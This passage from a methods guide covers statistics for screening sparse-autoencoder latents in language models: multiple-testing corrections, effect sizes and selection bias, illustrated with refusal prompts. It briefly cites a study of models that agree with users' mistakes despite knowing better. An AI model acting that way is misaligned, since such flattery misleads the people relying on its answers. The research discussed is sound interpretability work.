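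The table shows the cutoff that each procedure applies to each p-value. Holm starts at the top row and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its cutoff. The three procedures to the right of Holm find the lowest row in which the p-value meets its cutoff.

| p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | BH | Benjamini-Yekutieli | Storey ($\lambda=0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.005 | 0.0017 | 0.025 |
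| 0.004 | 0.0050 | 0.0056 | 0.010 | 0.0034 | 0.050 |
| 0.009 | 0.0050 | 0.0063 | 0.015 | 0.0051 | 0.075 |
| 0.015 | 0.0050 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | 0.0068 | 0.100 |
| 0.024 | 0.0050 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | 0.0085 | 0.125 |
| 0.041 | 0.0050 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | 0.0102 | 0.150 |
| 0.060 | 0.0050 | 0.0125 | 0.035 | 0.0119 | 0.175 |
| 0.19 | 0.0050 | 0.0167 | 0.040 | 0.0137 | 0.200 |
| 0.45 | 0.0050 | 0.0250 | 0.045 | 0.0154 | 0.225 |
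| 0.80 | 0.0050 | 0.0500 | 0.050 | 0.0171 | 0.250 |
| **Findings** | **2** | **2** | **5** | **1** | **8** |

Storey's method works better with thousands of tests that are independent or only weakly dependent, but SAE data can bias its estimate $\hat\pi_0$ in either direction. A latent that fires on only one of 200 prompts, half of them refused, always has a permutation p-value of 1. If half the dictionary is like that, $\hat\pi_0$ reaches 1 and the method has no advantage over BH. Invalid p-values are a worse problem because they can make $\hat\pi_0$ too low. In the example of 10,000 tokens treated as independent, only about 13.5% of the p-values would exceed 0.5, so $\hat\pi_0$ would be about 0.27. The researcher would conclude that 73% of latents are associated with refusal when none are.

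Papers often report q-values instead of cutoffs. *MultipleTesting.com*, a description of an online correction tool, defines a test's q-value as the lowest FDR at which the test would count as significant. *A statistical method for the conservative adjustment of false discovery rate (q-value)* calculates it as $m\hat\pi_0$ times the p-value, divided by the number of p-values at least as small, and credits this formula to Storey and Tibshirani. Many papers set $\hat\pi_0$ to 1, which makes the q-value the same as the BH-adjusted p-value. With that setting, the fifth latent on the list has a q-value of 0.048.

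Strictly speaking, Storey's method concerns the positive false discovery rate, the expected share of findings that are false, given that there is at least one finding. According to *Bon-EV*, Storey chose this rate because nobody is interested in the cases without findings. Benjamini and Hochberg had rejected this definition because the rate is always 1 when every null hypothesis is true, so no procedure can guarantee a rate below 5%.

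### From ten tests to 24,576

For one GPT-2 dictionary, the Bonferroni cutoff is $0.05/24{,}576\approx2.0\times10^{-6}$. Holm hardly helps, since its cutoff rises by less than 1% after 200 findings. If BH gives 200 findings, its cutoff is $200\times0.05/24{,}576\approx4.1\times10^{-4}$, or 200 times Bonferroni's. Benjamini-Yekutieli divides the BH cutoff by about 10.7, so it is looser than Bonferroni only if it gives at least 11 findings. Holm is the better choice for a researcher who expects just a handful of findings and wants a guarantee under any dependence.

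These cutoffs greatly reduce power. In the earlier example with 100 real associations, an uncorrected screen would give about 80 true findings and 1,224 false ones. On the same data, BH at 5% would give about six findings and Bonferroni about three. The correction removes nearly all the false findings along with more than 90% of the true ones. Recovering the true ones requires more prompts. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two means with 80% power takes 64 prompts per group without correction, but about 170 with BH in this example and about 255 with Bonferroni.

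A permutation test with $B$ shuffles can't give a p-value below $1/(B+1)$, so it needs about 490,000 shuffles to reach the Bonferroni cutoff. The computation is manageable because the same shuffled labels can be used for every latent. For 200 prompts, computing the differences in means takes about 2.4 trillion multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can do in seconds. BH needs fewer shuffles if there are many findings. With 10,000 shuffles, though, it gives either no findings or at least 50, because the smallest possible p-value, 1/10,001, is above the BH cutoff for every rank below 50.

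*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) illustrates this limit. The paper examines whether the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) behind false statements overlap with those behind agreeing with a user's mistakes. In one permutation test, Pandey reports $p<10^{-4}$ for all eight models, which is the floor for 10,000 shuffles. That is low enough to correct for eight tests, but not for separate tests of all 5,120 heads in Llama-3.1-70B, where the Bonferroni cutoff is about $10^{-5}$. Pandey also reports two bootstrap p-values as exactly 0. A p-value of 0 would remain significant after correction for any number of tests, so researchers should report the floor instead, which is about 0.0005 for 2,000 resamples.

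In 1993, Westfall and Young described a way to control the FWER with far fewer shuffles. After each shuffle, the researcher records the largest absolute test statistic among all the latents. A latent counts as a finding if the absolute value of its real statistic exceeds 95% of these maxima. A thousand shuffles are usually enough, because the method only has to locate the top 5% of one distribution. Each shuffle also preserves the correlations between latents, so the cutoff is looser than Bonferroni's when many latents fire together.

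Running more shuffles doesn't help with latents that rarely fire. With 100 refused and 100 answered prompts, a latent that fires on fewer than 19 prompts can't get a permutation p-value that passes the Bonferroni cutoff, even if all of those prompts are in the same group. This rules out any latent that fires on only 5% of the prompts, or 10 of the 200.

### What belongs in the family

The researcher chooses which tests to include in $m$, and that choice can determine whether a result counts as a finding. Benjamini and Hochberg discuss a trial that compared two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart attack patients. The trial's report claimed that one treatment lowered mortality, based on an uncorrected p-value of 0.0095. If the family is the 15 comparisons of clinical events, Bonferroni gives three findings, and BH adds mortality as a fourth. If the family were all 40 comparisons in the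 trial, mortality would have passed BH only if at least seven other results had passed too.

Separating the families was defensible in that case, because 11 of the 40 comparisons only checked that the patient groups were alike before treatment, and nobody would have reported one of those as a benefit of the drug. By the same reasoning, a workable rule for features is that the family should contain every test that could have produced the main finding. If a researcher searches 12 layers for latents associated with refusal, the family has $12\times24{,}576=294{,}912$ tests, even if the paper discusses only layer 8.

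Enlarging the family from one layer to all 12 makes Bonferroni's cutoff 12 times as strict, regardless of how many findings the added layers contribute. BH's cutoff depends on the proportion of tests that are findings. If each layer contributes 200 findings, the cutoff stays at $4.1\times10^{-4}$, but if layer 8 contributes 200 and the other 11 layers contribute none, it falls to $3.4\times10^{-5}$.

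Running BH on each layer separately is sometimes legitimate. Benjamini and Yekutieli note that controlling the FDR within each of several families also controls it over all of them together, provided the families are large and none consists only of true nulls. The second condition fails if no latent in any of the 12 layers is associated with refusal. Each layer then has up to a 5% chance of producing a finding, and if the layers were independent, the chance that at least one did would be up to 46%. Layers in the same residual stream carry much of the same information, so the true figure is lower, but it is still well above 5%. If a researcher then reports only a layer that produced findings, every reported finding is false.

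Guo and colleagues applied Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) at 5% within each of eleven tasks, such as naming capitals or adding numbers, and found 50 task-latent pairs in GPT-2. This controls the false discovery rate at 5% within each task, but the same rate applies to all 50 pairs together only if most of the tasks had some real associations to find.

The correction also has to account for every set of prompts tried. Someone who writes five sets of refusal prompts, tests every feature in the dictionary on each, and reports only the set with the clearest results has run five times as many tests as appear in the paper. They can report the result honestly by correcting for all five sets, or by treating them as exploration and running the reported test once on new prompts.

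Pandey is a good example of stating the family of tests. The paper intervened on the shared heads in six models with three methods and applied BH to all 18 results. Fourteen passed at 5%, and the paper lists the four that failed and offers explanations for them. In one model, for instance, two of the interventions could not raise the rate of agreeing with the user because it was already 100%. Readers can see what the correction covered even if they disagree with the explanations.

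### Removing latents without looking at the labels

Every additional test makes the correction stricter, so it helps to remove latents that are unlikely to reach significance. The removal has to be label-blind, meaning that it can't use the outcomes, and is usually based on overall firing rate. Shuffling the labels doesn't change how often a latent fires across all the prompts, so a permutation test on the remaining latents is as valid as before.

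Guo and colleagues kept only latents whose firing rates fell within a set range. This left 679 of 24,576 latents in GPT-2 and 648 of 131,072 in Gemma-2-9B. Testing only the 679 GPT-2 latents loosens the Bonferroni cutoff by a factor of 36, to about $7.4\times10^{-5}$. In the example with 200 prompts, a latent could then pass with 15 firings instead of 19.

Using the labels to choose which latents to test invalidates the correction. Suppose no latent is associated with refusal, and a researcher keeps the 1,000 with the smallest p-values and applies BH to those. If the tests are independent, the 1,000th smallest of 24,576 null p-values is about 0.041. The BH cutoff for the largest of 1,000 p-values is 0.05, so all 1,000 latents pass, and all are false positives. Keeping only latents that fire on at least ten refused prompts is a milder version of the same mistake, because it favours latents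 that happened to fire more on refused prompts.

A researcher interested in a particular topic, such as weapons, can also use the machine-written descriptions to test only latents described as responding to it. This filter is label-blind as long as the descriptions come from other texts. A wrong description may exclude a relevant latent, but it can't create a false finding.

Enkhbayar kept only the 512 latents with the highest average activation and acknowledges that this filter may miss rare but important features. Features that matter for safety may well be rare, since a latent that tracks a dangerous topic should be inactive on most text. To test such features, a researcher needs prompts that activate them often enough.

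### Holm or Benjamini-Hochberg

Benjamini and Hochberg base the choice of error rate on how the results will be used. Controlling the FWER makes sense when a single false finding would make the conclusion wrong. Controlling the FDR suits screening, such as testing chemicals for drug development, where the aim is to find many candidates without passing too many false ones to the next stage.

The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the right error rate to control in a paper that describes each latent by hand. Readers will remember the three latents with names and examples, and if one is a false positive, the paper's explanation of it is wrong. Holm's correction is the natural choice, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi used it in their audit of GPT-2's errors.

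BH is better when the findings are candidates for ablation. Ablating 200 latents one at a time on 300 prompts takes up to 60,000 runs, compared with 7.4 million for the whole dictionary. At an FDR of 5%, about 10 of the 200 would be false, wasting about 3,000 runs. That is few enough that a level of 10% or 20% could be sensible if it adds more real candidates. Ablation tests a different claim, though, so checking the associations requires new prompts.

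Researchers should choose the correction procedure and its level before they see the p-values. On the list of ten, different choices give between one and eight findings, so a researcher who chooses afterwards can get almost any number in that range.

### What control of the false discovery rate leaves open

Enkhbayar selected 129 latents at a target FDR of 10%, using knockoffs instead of BH, and suggests that researchers can now report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives". Controlling the FDR doesn't justify that statement. The 10% bounds the average share of false findings over many repetitions of the study, and one particular list of 129 could contain 3 false findings or 40. Benjamini and Hochberg explain why no procedure can bound the share in every list. If all the nulls are true, a single finding makes the false share 100%, so the only way to guarantee a low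 share is to report nothing.

Enkhbayar also concludes that the roughly 75% of latents that weren't selected carry no signal relevant to the task. That doesn't follow either, because FDR control doesn't limit how many real associations a study misses.

The guarantee also applies only to the complete list of findings. Suppose BH at 5% gives 1,000 findings, of which 900 are latents that fire on a single obvious word, such as "kill", and 100 look interesting enough to write about. The procedure allows about 50 false findings on average. If the word detectors are all genuine, all 50 are among the interesting 100, and half of the findings the paper discusses are false. At the 10% level, all 100 could be false. The easy findings cause this by loosening the p-value cutoff for the others, which is about 0.002 with 1,000 findings compared with 0.0002 with 100.

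The remedy is to separate the groups before testing. A researcher can measure, without using the labels, what fraction of each latent's firings fall on its most frequent token. They can then put the word detectors, whose fraction is high, in one family and the rest in another, and run BH on each family separately. Sorting the findings after testing by which ones look interesting doesn't restore BH's guarantee on the false discovery rate.

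Findings close to the cutoff are also less reliable than the average finding. Suppose BH gives 200 findings with a cutoff of 0.0004, and only 10 of them have p-values between 0.0002 and 0.0004. If nearly all the nulls are true, chance should put about five latents in that range, so roughly half of those 10 findings are false, although the rate for the whole list is about 5%. The local false discovery rate measures this risk for a single result. *MultipleTesting.com* recommends it for following up a particular finding, but warns that it is hard to estimate precisely because it also requires the distribution of p-values among the real associations.

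Correlation between latents makes the actual share of false findings vary much more from one sample to the next. Suppose 1,000 latents have associations so strong that BH at 5% always detects them, and the other 23,576 have none. If the 23,576 are independent, the list will usually contain between 36 and 65 false findings, or 3.5% to 6% of the total. If they instead come in blocks of 100 that always fire together, and therefore share a p-value, the FDR is still about 4.8%, but about 59% of samples produce no false findings. Another 30% produce one false block, which makes 9% of the list false, and in the remaining 11% the false share is at least 17%.

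Real latents can overlap heavily without being exact copies. Guo and colleagues estimated that, in GPT-2, the rest of the activations predict more than 99% of the variation along the typical latent direction they had selected. A researcher can see how much this overlap matters by shuffling the labels across prompts many times and running the entire screen on each shuffle. With BH at 5%, about 95% of the shuffles or more should produce no findings. If the others each produce hundreds, many of the findings in a long list from the real data may come from a single coincidence.

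## Measuring how large a difference is and combining that with significance

The difference in a latent's activation between refused and answered prompts can be very small and still be statistically significant after correction for 24,576 tests. A p-value depends on both the size of the difference and the number of prompts, so a researcher has to report the size separately.

### Cohen's d

A raw difference in mean activation is hard to interpret without knowing how much the latent varies. A gap of 0.3 is large if the latent usually stays within 0.1 of its mean, and tiny if it ranges from 0 to 40. Cohen's d divides the gap by the pooled standard deviation $s_p$:

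$$d=\frac{\bar z_1-\bar z_0}{s_p},\qquad s_p=\sqrt{\frac{(n_1-1)s_1^2+(n_0-1)s_0^2}{n_1+n_0-2}}.$$

Here $\bar z_1$ and $s_1$ are the latent's mean and standard deviation over the $n_1$ refused prompts, and the subscript 0 marks the same quantities for the answered ones. If a latent averages 1.4 on refused prompts and 1.1 on answered ones, with a standard deviation of 0.6 in each group, then d is 0.5.

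In small samples d tends to come out slightly too large. *Current Research and Statistical Practices in Sport Science* gives the usual remedy, Hedges' correction, which multiplies d by

$$1-\frac{3}{4(n_1+n_0)-9}.$$

This lowers d by about 4% with ten prompts per group and by about 0.4% with 100, so it rarely matters in a study of features.

For two independent groups, the ordinary t statistic is d times a factor that depends only on the sample sizes:

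$$t=d\sqrt{\frac{n_1n_0}{n_1+n_0}}.$$

With $n$ prompts in each group the factor is $\sqrt{n/2}$, so any true difference, however small, becomes significant with enough prompts. With 10,000 prompts per group the factor is 70.7, and a d of 0.067 reaches the 4.75 standard errors needed for significance after a Bonferroni correction for 24,576 tests.

A d of 0.067 is a small difference. Suppose we pick one refused and one answered prompt at random and guess that the one with the higher activation was refused. If activations are normally distributed with the same standard deviation in both groups, the guess is right with probability $\Phi(d/\sqrt2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At this d, that is 52%, against 50% for a coin toss. *Not normal*, a simulation study of effect sizes for skewed psychological data, calls this probability the common language effect size, and in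 machine learning it is usually called AUC (area under the curve).

| Prompts per group | Smallest d that passes Bonferroni | Pairs sorted correctly at that d |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.01 | 76% |
| 200 | 0.48 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.21 | 56% |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 52% |

If each refused prompt is paired with a closely worded answered prompt, a researcher can divide the mean difference by the standard deviation of the differences within pairs to get an effect size called $d_z$. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, a primer for psychologists, recommends effect sizes that take the correlation within pairs into account when the question is about change within individuals. But $d_z$ and d are not interchangeable. If the activations of paired prompts have a correlation of 0.8, a d of 0.5 corresponds to a $d_z$ of 0.79, so researchers have to state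 which standard deviation they used.

### Latents that are usually silent

The usual relationship between d and the share of correctly sorted pairs does not hold for sparse latents. Suppose a latent fires at strength 5 on 10% of 1,000 refused prompts and on 1% of 1,000 answered ones. Its mean activations are 0.5 and 0.05, and the pooled standard deviation is about 1.12, so d is about 0.40 and t is about 9. If the data were normal, a latent with a d of 0.40 would sort 61% of pairs correctly.

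In fact, only the refused prompt activates the latent in 9.9% of pairs, and only the answered one in 0.9%. The remaining 89.2% are ties, nearly all of them between two zeros. Counting each tie as half a success gives

$$\text{AUC}=0.099+\frac{0.892}{2}=0.545.$$

The result depends heavily on how ties are treated. *Not normal* also gives a formula that leaves ties out, which returns 0.917 on these data. That number describes how reliable the latent is when it distinguishes the two prompts at all, which is reasonable to measure but is not the AUC. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, looked for latents connected with step-by-step reasoning in six language models. Their definition of AUC counts only strict wins, whereas standard software counts each tie as half a win. Applied literally to this latent, their definition would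 give 0.099.

Sparsity also limits how large d can get. If a latent fires on a share $p$ of the refused prompts and never on the answered ones, and the groups are equal in size, then in large samples

$$d\le\sqrt{\frac{2p}{1-p}}.$$

The limit is 0.14 for a latent that fires on 1% of refused prompts and 0.47 for one that fires on 10%. A latent has to fire on at least 24% of refused prompts to reach 0.8. A latent could therefore detect one rare danger perfectly, for example by firing on every request about nerve agents and on nothing else, and still rank low by d.

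The relative sizes of the groups also affect d, because the pooled standard deviation gives more weight to the larger group. With 200 refused prompts and 1,800 answered ones, the latent with firing rates of 10% and 1% has a d of 0.67 instead of 0.40. With 1,800 refused and 200 answered, it has a d of 0.31. Its AUC is 0.545 in every case.

### Choosing a measure

The table compares four invented latents, each on 1,000 refused and 1,000 answered prompts.

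| Latent | Raw difference | d | AUC | Ratio of firing rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional: fires at 5 on 10% of refused and 1% of answered prompts | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.545 | 10 |
| Rare: fires at 5 on 1% of refused and no answered prompts | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.505 | infinite |
| Constant: always active, with means of 5.2 and 5.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.611 | 1 |
| Frequent: fires at 5 on 60% of refused and 20% of answered prompts | 2.00 | 0.89 | 0.700 | 3 |

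The occasional and constant latents have the same d, but they would be useful for different things. The constant latent provides weak evidence about whether the model refuses each prompt. The occasional latent usually provides no evidence, but when it fires on these balanced data, the model has refused the prompt 91% of the time.

The ratio of firing rates is the only measure in the table that favours the rare latent, but it is very unstable when there are few firings. Three firings against one give a ratio of 3. Ma and colleagues stabilise the ratio by adding 0.01 to both rates, which lowers the occasional latent's ratio from 10 to 5.5. This also hides very rare latents, since firing rates of 0.1% and 0.01% then give a ratio of 1.09 instead of 10.

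Ma and colleagues ranked the latents in one layer of Gemma-3-4B by d, by AUC and by the ratio of firing rates, and the three top-100 lists overlapped substantially. But all three lists included only latents with a d of at least 0.3, an AUC of at least 0.6 and a Bonferroni-corrected p-value of at most 0.01. A latent that is silent on ordinary text must fire on at least 20% of the reasoning texts to reach an AUC of 0.6. This agreement therefore holds for common latents, and there is no reason to expect it for rare ones.

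SAE directions usually have length 1, so the raw difference in means is the average distance by which a latent separates the two groups along its direction in the reconstructed activations. A latent with means of 0.02 and 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.01 has a d of 1. Another with means of 6 and 4 and a standard deviation of 4 has a d of 0.5, but it separates the groups by 200 times the distance.

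Biologists face the same choice when they rank genes. *Topconfects* (Harrison, Pattison and colleagues, 2019) compared tumours with normal tissue from breast cancer patients and found significant differences in 13,784 of 17,932 genes, far too many to follow up. Ranking by p-value put cell division genes at the top, including some that changed only moderately but very consistently from patient to patient. Ranking by a lower bound on the size of the change gave higher places to genes involved in blood vessels and in signalling between cells.

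Harrison and colleagues consider d suitable for finding markers of a disease, where the signal has to exceed the background variation. By the same logic, d or AUC suits a researcher who wants a latent that detects refusals. A researcher choosing latents to ablate should look at the raw difference too.

Vector length also complicates comparisons of raw activations. In a standard SAE, a latent responds in proportion to both how well the model's activation vector aligns with it and how long that vector is. Naihin and Stambler (2026) point out in *Size Doesn't Matter* that in most modern language models the next layer rescales the vector before using it, so its length has little influence. When they swapped the directions of activation vectors between random tokens, the model's output changed 219 times as much as when they swapped the lengths. If refused prompts produce longer vectors, many latents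 will differ between the groups because of a length difference that the model mostly discards. This affects d as well as the raw difference, and comparing the average vector length in the two groups is a quick check for it.

### Small, medium and large

Jacob Cohen proposed the widely used convention, intended for the behavioural sciences, that a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. For normal data, these values correspond to sorting 56%, 64% and 71% of pairs correctly. *Current Research and Statistical Practices in Sport Science* lists guidelines that sport scientists later drew up for their own field. Nobody seems to have calibrated any for the latents of a language model, and I see no reason why Cohen's should fit. A d of 0.8 would be impressive for a new way of teaching children to read, but a safety monitor with the same d would be close to useless because it would put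 29% of pairs in the wrong order.

The labels also depend on how a researcher summarises each prompt. Suppose a latent has a d of 0.2 when calculated on single tokens. Averaging over 50 tokens per prompt leaves the difference in means unchanged but shrinks the standard deviation. If the intraclass correlation between tokens in the same prompt is 0.3, d rises to 0.36. If it is 0.02, d rises to 1.0, which changes the label from small to large.

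*An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong, reports some of the largest d values. It used 688 short texts of 20 kinds, such as Python code, Spanish phrases and arithmetic in symbols, and looked for features that fire on one kind but rarely on the others. The selected features had an average d of 5.11 in GPT-2 small and 7.22 in Gemma 2 9B. By comparison, *Not normal* says that values beyond 3 are rare in practice, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi's strongest latent in GPT-2 had a d of 2.93.

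This is partly because Python is easy to tell from Spanish, and probably also because of the group sizes. Each kind of text had about 34 examples, while the comparison set had several hundred. For example, suppose a latent averages 20 on Spanish texts, with a standard deviation of 8, and is always 0 on other texts. Its d is about 3.5 if the two groups are equal in size, but about 10.9 with 34 Spanish texts and 600 others, because the 600 zeros shrink the pooled standard deviation. The latent separates the groups perfectly in both cases. A large d is also weak evidence that a feature affects the model's behaviour. In the same study, ablating the selected features changed the output in only 4 of 12 mathematical conditions in GPT-2 and 2 of 12 in Gemma.

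Comparing effect sizes within the same data is more informative than using Cohen's labels. A researcher can report the d of prompt length, of a latent that detects the word "kill", and of the strongest latent after shuffling the "refused" and "answered" labels. If prompt length separates refused from answered prompts with a d of 0.9, a latent with a d of 0.8 is not a notable finding.

### Volcano plots and double cutoffs

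Biologists often show effect size and significance together in a volcano plot. Each gene is a point whose horizontal position is the size of its effect and whose vertical position is $-\log_{10}p$, so a p-value of $10^{-6}$ lies at height 6. Large, significant effects appear at the top left and top right, and significant but trivial ones at the top centre.

A volcano plot of SAE latents is useful only if its two axes show different information. A screen uses the same number of prompts for every latent, so t is the same multiple of d for all of them. If the horizontal axis is d and the p-values come from an ordinary t-test, all 24,576 points fall on a single curve. Harrison and colleagues make the related point that ranking genes by p-value from such a test gives the same order as ranking them by d. A useful plot would have the raw difference or the AUC on the horizontal axis.

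A double cutoff keeps only the points beyond both a vertical and a horizontal line on the plot. For example, it might keep latents with a BH-adjusted p-value below 0.05 and a raw difference above 1. Two guides to the gene analysis software edgeR, *From reads to genes to pathways* and *edgeR v4*, warn that a double cutoff can break control of the false discovery rate and tends to favour genes with low expression.

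The same thing can happen with latents, because BH's guarantee covers only its complete list of findings. If the false findings are mostly latents that fire rarely but strongly, their apparent differences are large, and a cutoff on the raw difference will remove a larger share of the true findings than of the false ones. Passing both cutoffs also doesn't show that a latent's true difference exceeds 1, because a latent whose true difference is 0.99 will pass the second cutoff in nearly half of all samples.

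Ma and colleagues classified features using cutoffs for both effect size and statistical significance. They took the tokens that most strongly activate a candidate reasoning feature, inserted a few of them into ordinary text, and tested whether the feature's activation rose. Each comparison used 500 texts with the inserted tokens and 500 without. They tried eight ways of inserting the tokens and classified the feature using the one that gave the largest effect size (Cohen's d).

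| Class | d | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | below 0.01 |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | below 0.01 |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | below 0.05 |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2, or any d if p is 0.05 or more | see left |

In the main experiments, between 45% and 90% of candidates fell into one of the three token-driven classes.

The rule's weak point is the last row, which treats a p-value of 0.05 or more as evidence of a negligible effect. With 20 texts per group, an estimated d of 0.6 gives a p-value of about 0.07, so the rule would classify the feature as context-dependent. But the 95% confidence interval for d would run from about −0.03 to 1.23, so the data would be compatible with anything from no effect to a very large one.

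This did no harm in the study itself. With 500 texts per group, a d of 0.2 already has a p-value of about 0.002, so d alone determines a feature's class. The problem would arise if the rule were used with a smaller sample. The rule also has no class for a feature with a d of 0.6 and a p-value of 0.03, which could occur in a smaller sample.

The standard way to show that an effect is negligible is an equivalence test. At the 5% level, the test requires the whole 90% confidence interval for d to lie inside a range of negligible values, here −0.2 to 0.2. With 500 texts per group, the interval extends about 0.10 to each side of the estimate, so a feature with an estimated d of 0.05 would pass and one with 0.15 would remain undecided.

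Choosing the largest of eight values of d also makes features more likely to be placed in the token-driven classes. Suppose a feature's true d is 0.1 for all eight methods of inserting tokens. A single estimate would reach 0.2 about 6% of the time, but the largest of eight independent estimates would do so more than a third of the time. Fixing the insertion method in advance, or choosing it on separate texts, would remove this bias.

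### Testing against a minimum effect

A better way to combine size and significance is to build the minimum size into the null hypothesis. McCarthy and Smyth (2009), in *Testing significance relative to a fold-change threshold is a TREAT*, introduced such a test for genes. For a latent, the null hypothesis becomes

$$|\delta_j|\le\delta_0,$$

where $\delta_j$ is the true difference in means and $\delta_0$ is the smallest difference worth reporting. The null now covers a whole range of values, so the test computes the p-value at the edge of the range, where the null is hardest to reject. If $\hat\delta$ is the observed difference, SE its standard error and $T$ a variable with the t distribution, then

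$$p=P\!\left(T\ge\frac{|\hat\delta|-\delta_0}{\text{SE}}\right)+P\!\left(T\ge\frac{|\hat\delta|+\delta_0}{\text{SE}}\right).$$

Setting $\delta_0$ to zero gives the ordinary two-sided t-test. TREAT uses a modified t statistic that stabilizes each gene's variance estimate using data from the other genes. *Statistical analysis of differential gene expression relative to a fold change threshold* adapts the method to the ordinary t statistic. In either version, the researcher can correct the p-values with Holm or BH, and a significant result then supports the claim that the difference exceeds $\delta_0$.

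One can test d in the same way, with the approximate standard error

$$\text{SE}(d)=\sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_0}{n_1n_0}+\frac{d^2}{2(n_1+n_0)}}.$$

If a latent has an estimated d of 0.6 on 200 prompts per group, the standard error is 0.102. The estimate is then about 5.9 standard errors from zero, which is enough to pass Bonferroni, but only about one standard error above 0.5, which gives a p-value of about 0.16. We can therefore conclude that the latent differs between the groups, but not that its true d exceeds 0.5.

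Minimum-effect tests therefore need many more prompts. If the true d is 0.6, an 80% chance of showing that it exceeds zero requires about 45 prompts per group, while the same chance of showing that it exceeds 0.5 requires about 1,300. The formula for the standard error of d assumes normal data. For the latent with firing rates of 10% and 1%, it gives 0.045, but the correct value is about 0.034. A bootstrap avoids this assumption by recomputing d on many random resamples of whole prompts.

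Choosing the minimum effect is the hard part. Harrison and colleagues found no obvious way to do it for genes, so they instead fix the false discovery rate and report, for each gene, the largest minimum effect at which it would still be a finding. For the latent with a d of 0.6, the same approach gives a largest minimum of 0.43 if it is the only latent tested, and 0.13 with a Bonferroni correction for 24,576 latents.

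Ranking by this number places latents with good evidence of a strong effect above those that only appear strong. In simulations, Harrison and colleagues found that the method produced fewer false findings than the 5% it allowed. One reason is that the test assumes the worst case, in which true effects lie right at the edge of the null, while most of the simulated effects were close to zero. This caution also makes the method miss some real effects.

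### The winner's curse

Suppose a researcher has 50 prompts per group and no latent has any association with refusal. Each estimated d has a standard error of 0.2, and the great majority of estimates lie between −0.4 and 0.4. But the largest of 24,576 independent and roughly normal estimates will typically be a little over 0.8. A researcher who reported only the latent with that estimate could call its effect large. With 1,000 prompts per group, the largest estimate would be only about 0.18.

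The same thing happens to real associations. Picking the largest of thousands of measured effects tends to select those that chance has exaggerated, which is known as the winner's curse. A strict correction for multiple tests reduces false findings, but it makes the true ones that pass look stronger than they are. Suppose a latent's true d is 0.3 and the researcher has 200 prompts per group. The estimate has to reach 0.48 to pass Bonferroni. About 3.5% of samples reach it, and their average estimate is 0.52. With an uncorrected threshold of p < 0.05, the average estimate among significant results would be 0.33.

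Harrison and colleagues repeated the breast cancer analysis with only ten randomly chosen patients. The gene COMP, which ranked 45th in the full dataset, rose to third place. Its reported lower bound was small, so readers could see that its true effect might be small too, which they could not have seen from a ranking by estimated effect alone.

The winner's curse explains very little of the measured difference when the sample is large and the effects are strong. Ma and colleagues chose their top 100 features using 1,000 texts per group, where chance alone would produce a d of no more than about 0.2. The selected features had an average d between 0.675 and 1.043 in the main experiments, so they do respond differently to the two kinds of text. This does not show whether they have anything to do with reasoning.

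### Honest estimates for selected features

The cleanest remedy is to use one set of prompts to select latents and another to estimate their effects. Chance differences in the first set don't carry over to the second, so the new estimates are not inflated. In *Latent Space Projections and Atlases, a Cautionary Tale in Deep Neuroimaging*, Gorriz, Segovia and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder on brain scans and gave the same advice, calling for a strict separation between training data and evaluation.

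All prompts from one template have to go into the same set, as in grouped cross-validation. The researcher also has to report every latent on the shortlist, including those whose effects shrink to zero, because reporting only the latents that still show an effect would be a second round of selection.

Splitting existing data reduces statistical power. With 400 prompts per group, a latent needs an estimated d of 0.34 to pass Bonferroni correction. Setting aside half the prompts for estimation raises that to 0.48. Biologists often have to accept this loss because patients are scarce. Language model researchers can usually write or generate another few hundred prompts easily, so they rarely have a good reason to report an effect size only from the data that selected the latent.

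When new prompts are unavailable, shrinkage can reduce the exaggeration. It uses the spread of all the estimates to work out how much of it is noise. Suppose the 24,576 values of d have a standard deviation of 0.25, and each has a standard error of 0.2. If the true values follow a normal distribution around zero, their variance is about $0.25^2-0.2^2=0.0225$, and the best estimate of each true value is the observed one multiplied by

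$$\frac{0.0225}{0.0225+0.04}=0.36.$$

A latent with an observed d of 0.9 then has an estimated true d of about 0.32. This estimate depends heavily on the assumed distribution. If nearly all latents have no association and a few have very strong ones, the formula shrinks the strong ones far too much. Harrison and colleagues mention gene analysis software that fits more flexible distributions, but they note that nobody knows the right form for genes. The right form for latents is also unknown.

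A third approach keeps the original estimates and widens their confidence intervals. Ordinary 95% intervals fail after selection, because the selected latents are the ones whose estimates are most likely to be far off. A later rule by Benjamini and Yekutieli controls the false coverage-statement rate, which is the expected share of reported intervals that miss the true value. If a researcher selects $R$ latents out of $m$ and wants that share to be at most $q$, each interval needs a confidence level of

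$$1-\frac{Rq}{m}.$$

With 200 latents selected out of 24,576 and $q=0.05$, the confidence level is 99.96%, and the interval extends 3.54 standard errors to each side instead of 1.96. For the latent with an estimated d of 0.6 on 200 prompts per group, this adjustment would widen the interval from 0.40–0.80 to 0.24–0.96. *Reporting FDR analogous confidence intervals for the log fold change* describes such intervals for gene studies and uses them to sort genes by how relevant their changes are likely to be.

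These intervals are still centred on the inflated estimate, and they are valid only for the full set of selected latents. If the researcher reports only the ten latents with the largest d, $R$ is 10 and the interval widens to between 0.16 and 1.04. Testing the same ten latents on 200 new prompts per group would give estimates that the selection has not inflated, and intervals that hold for all ten at once would extend only about 0.29 to each side.

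## Separating features that carry the same information

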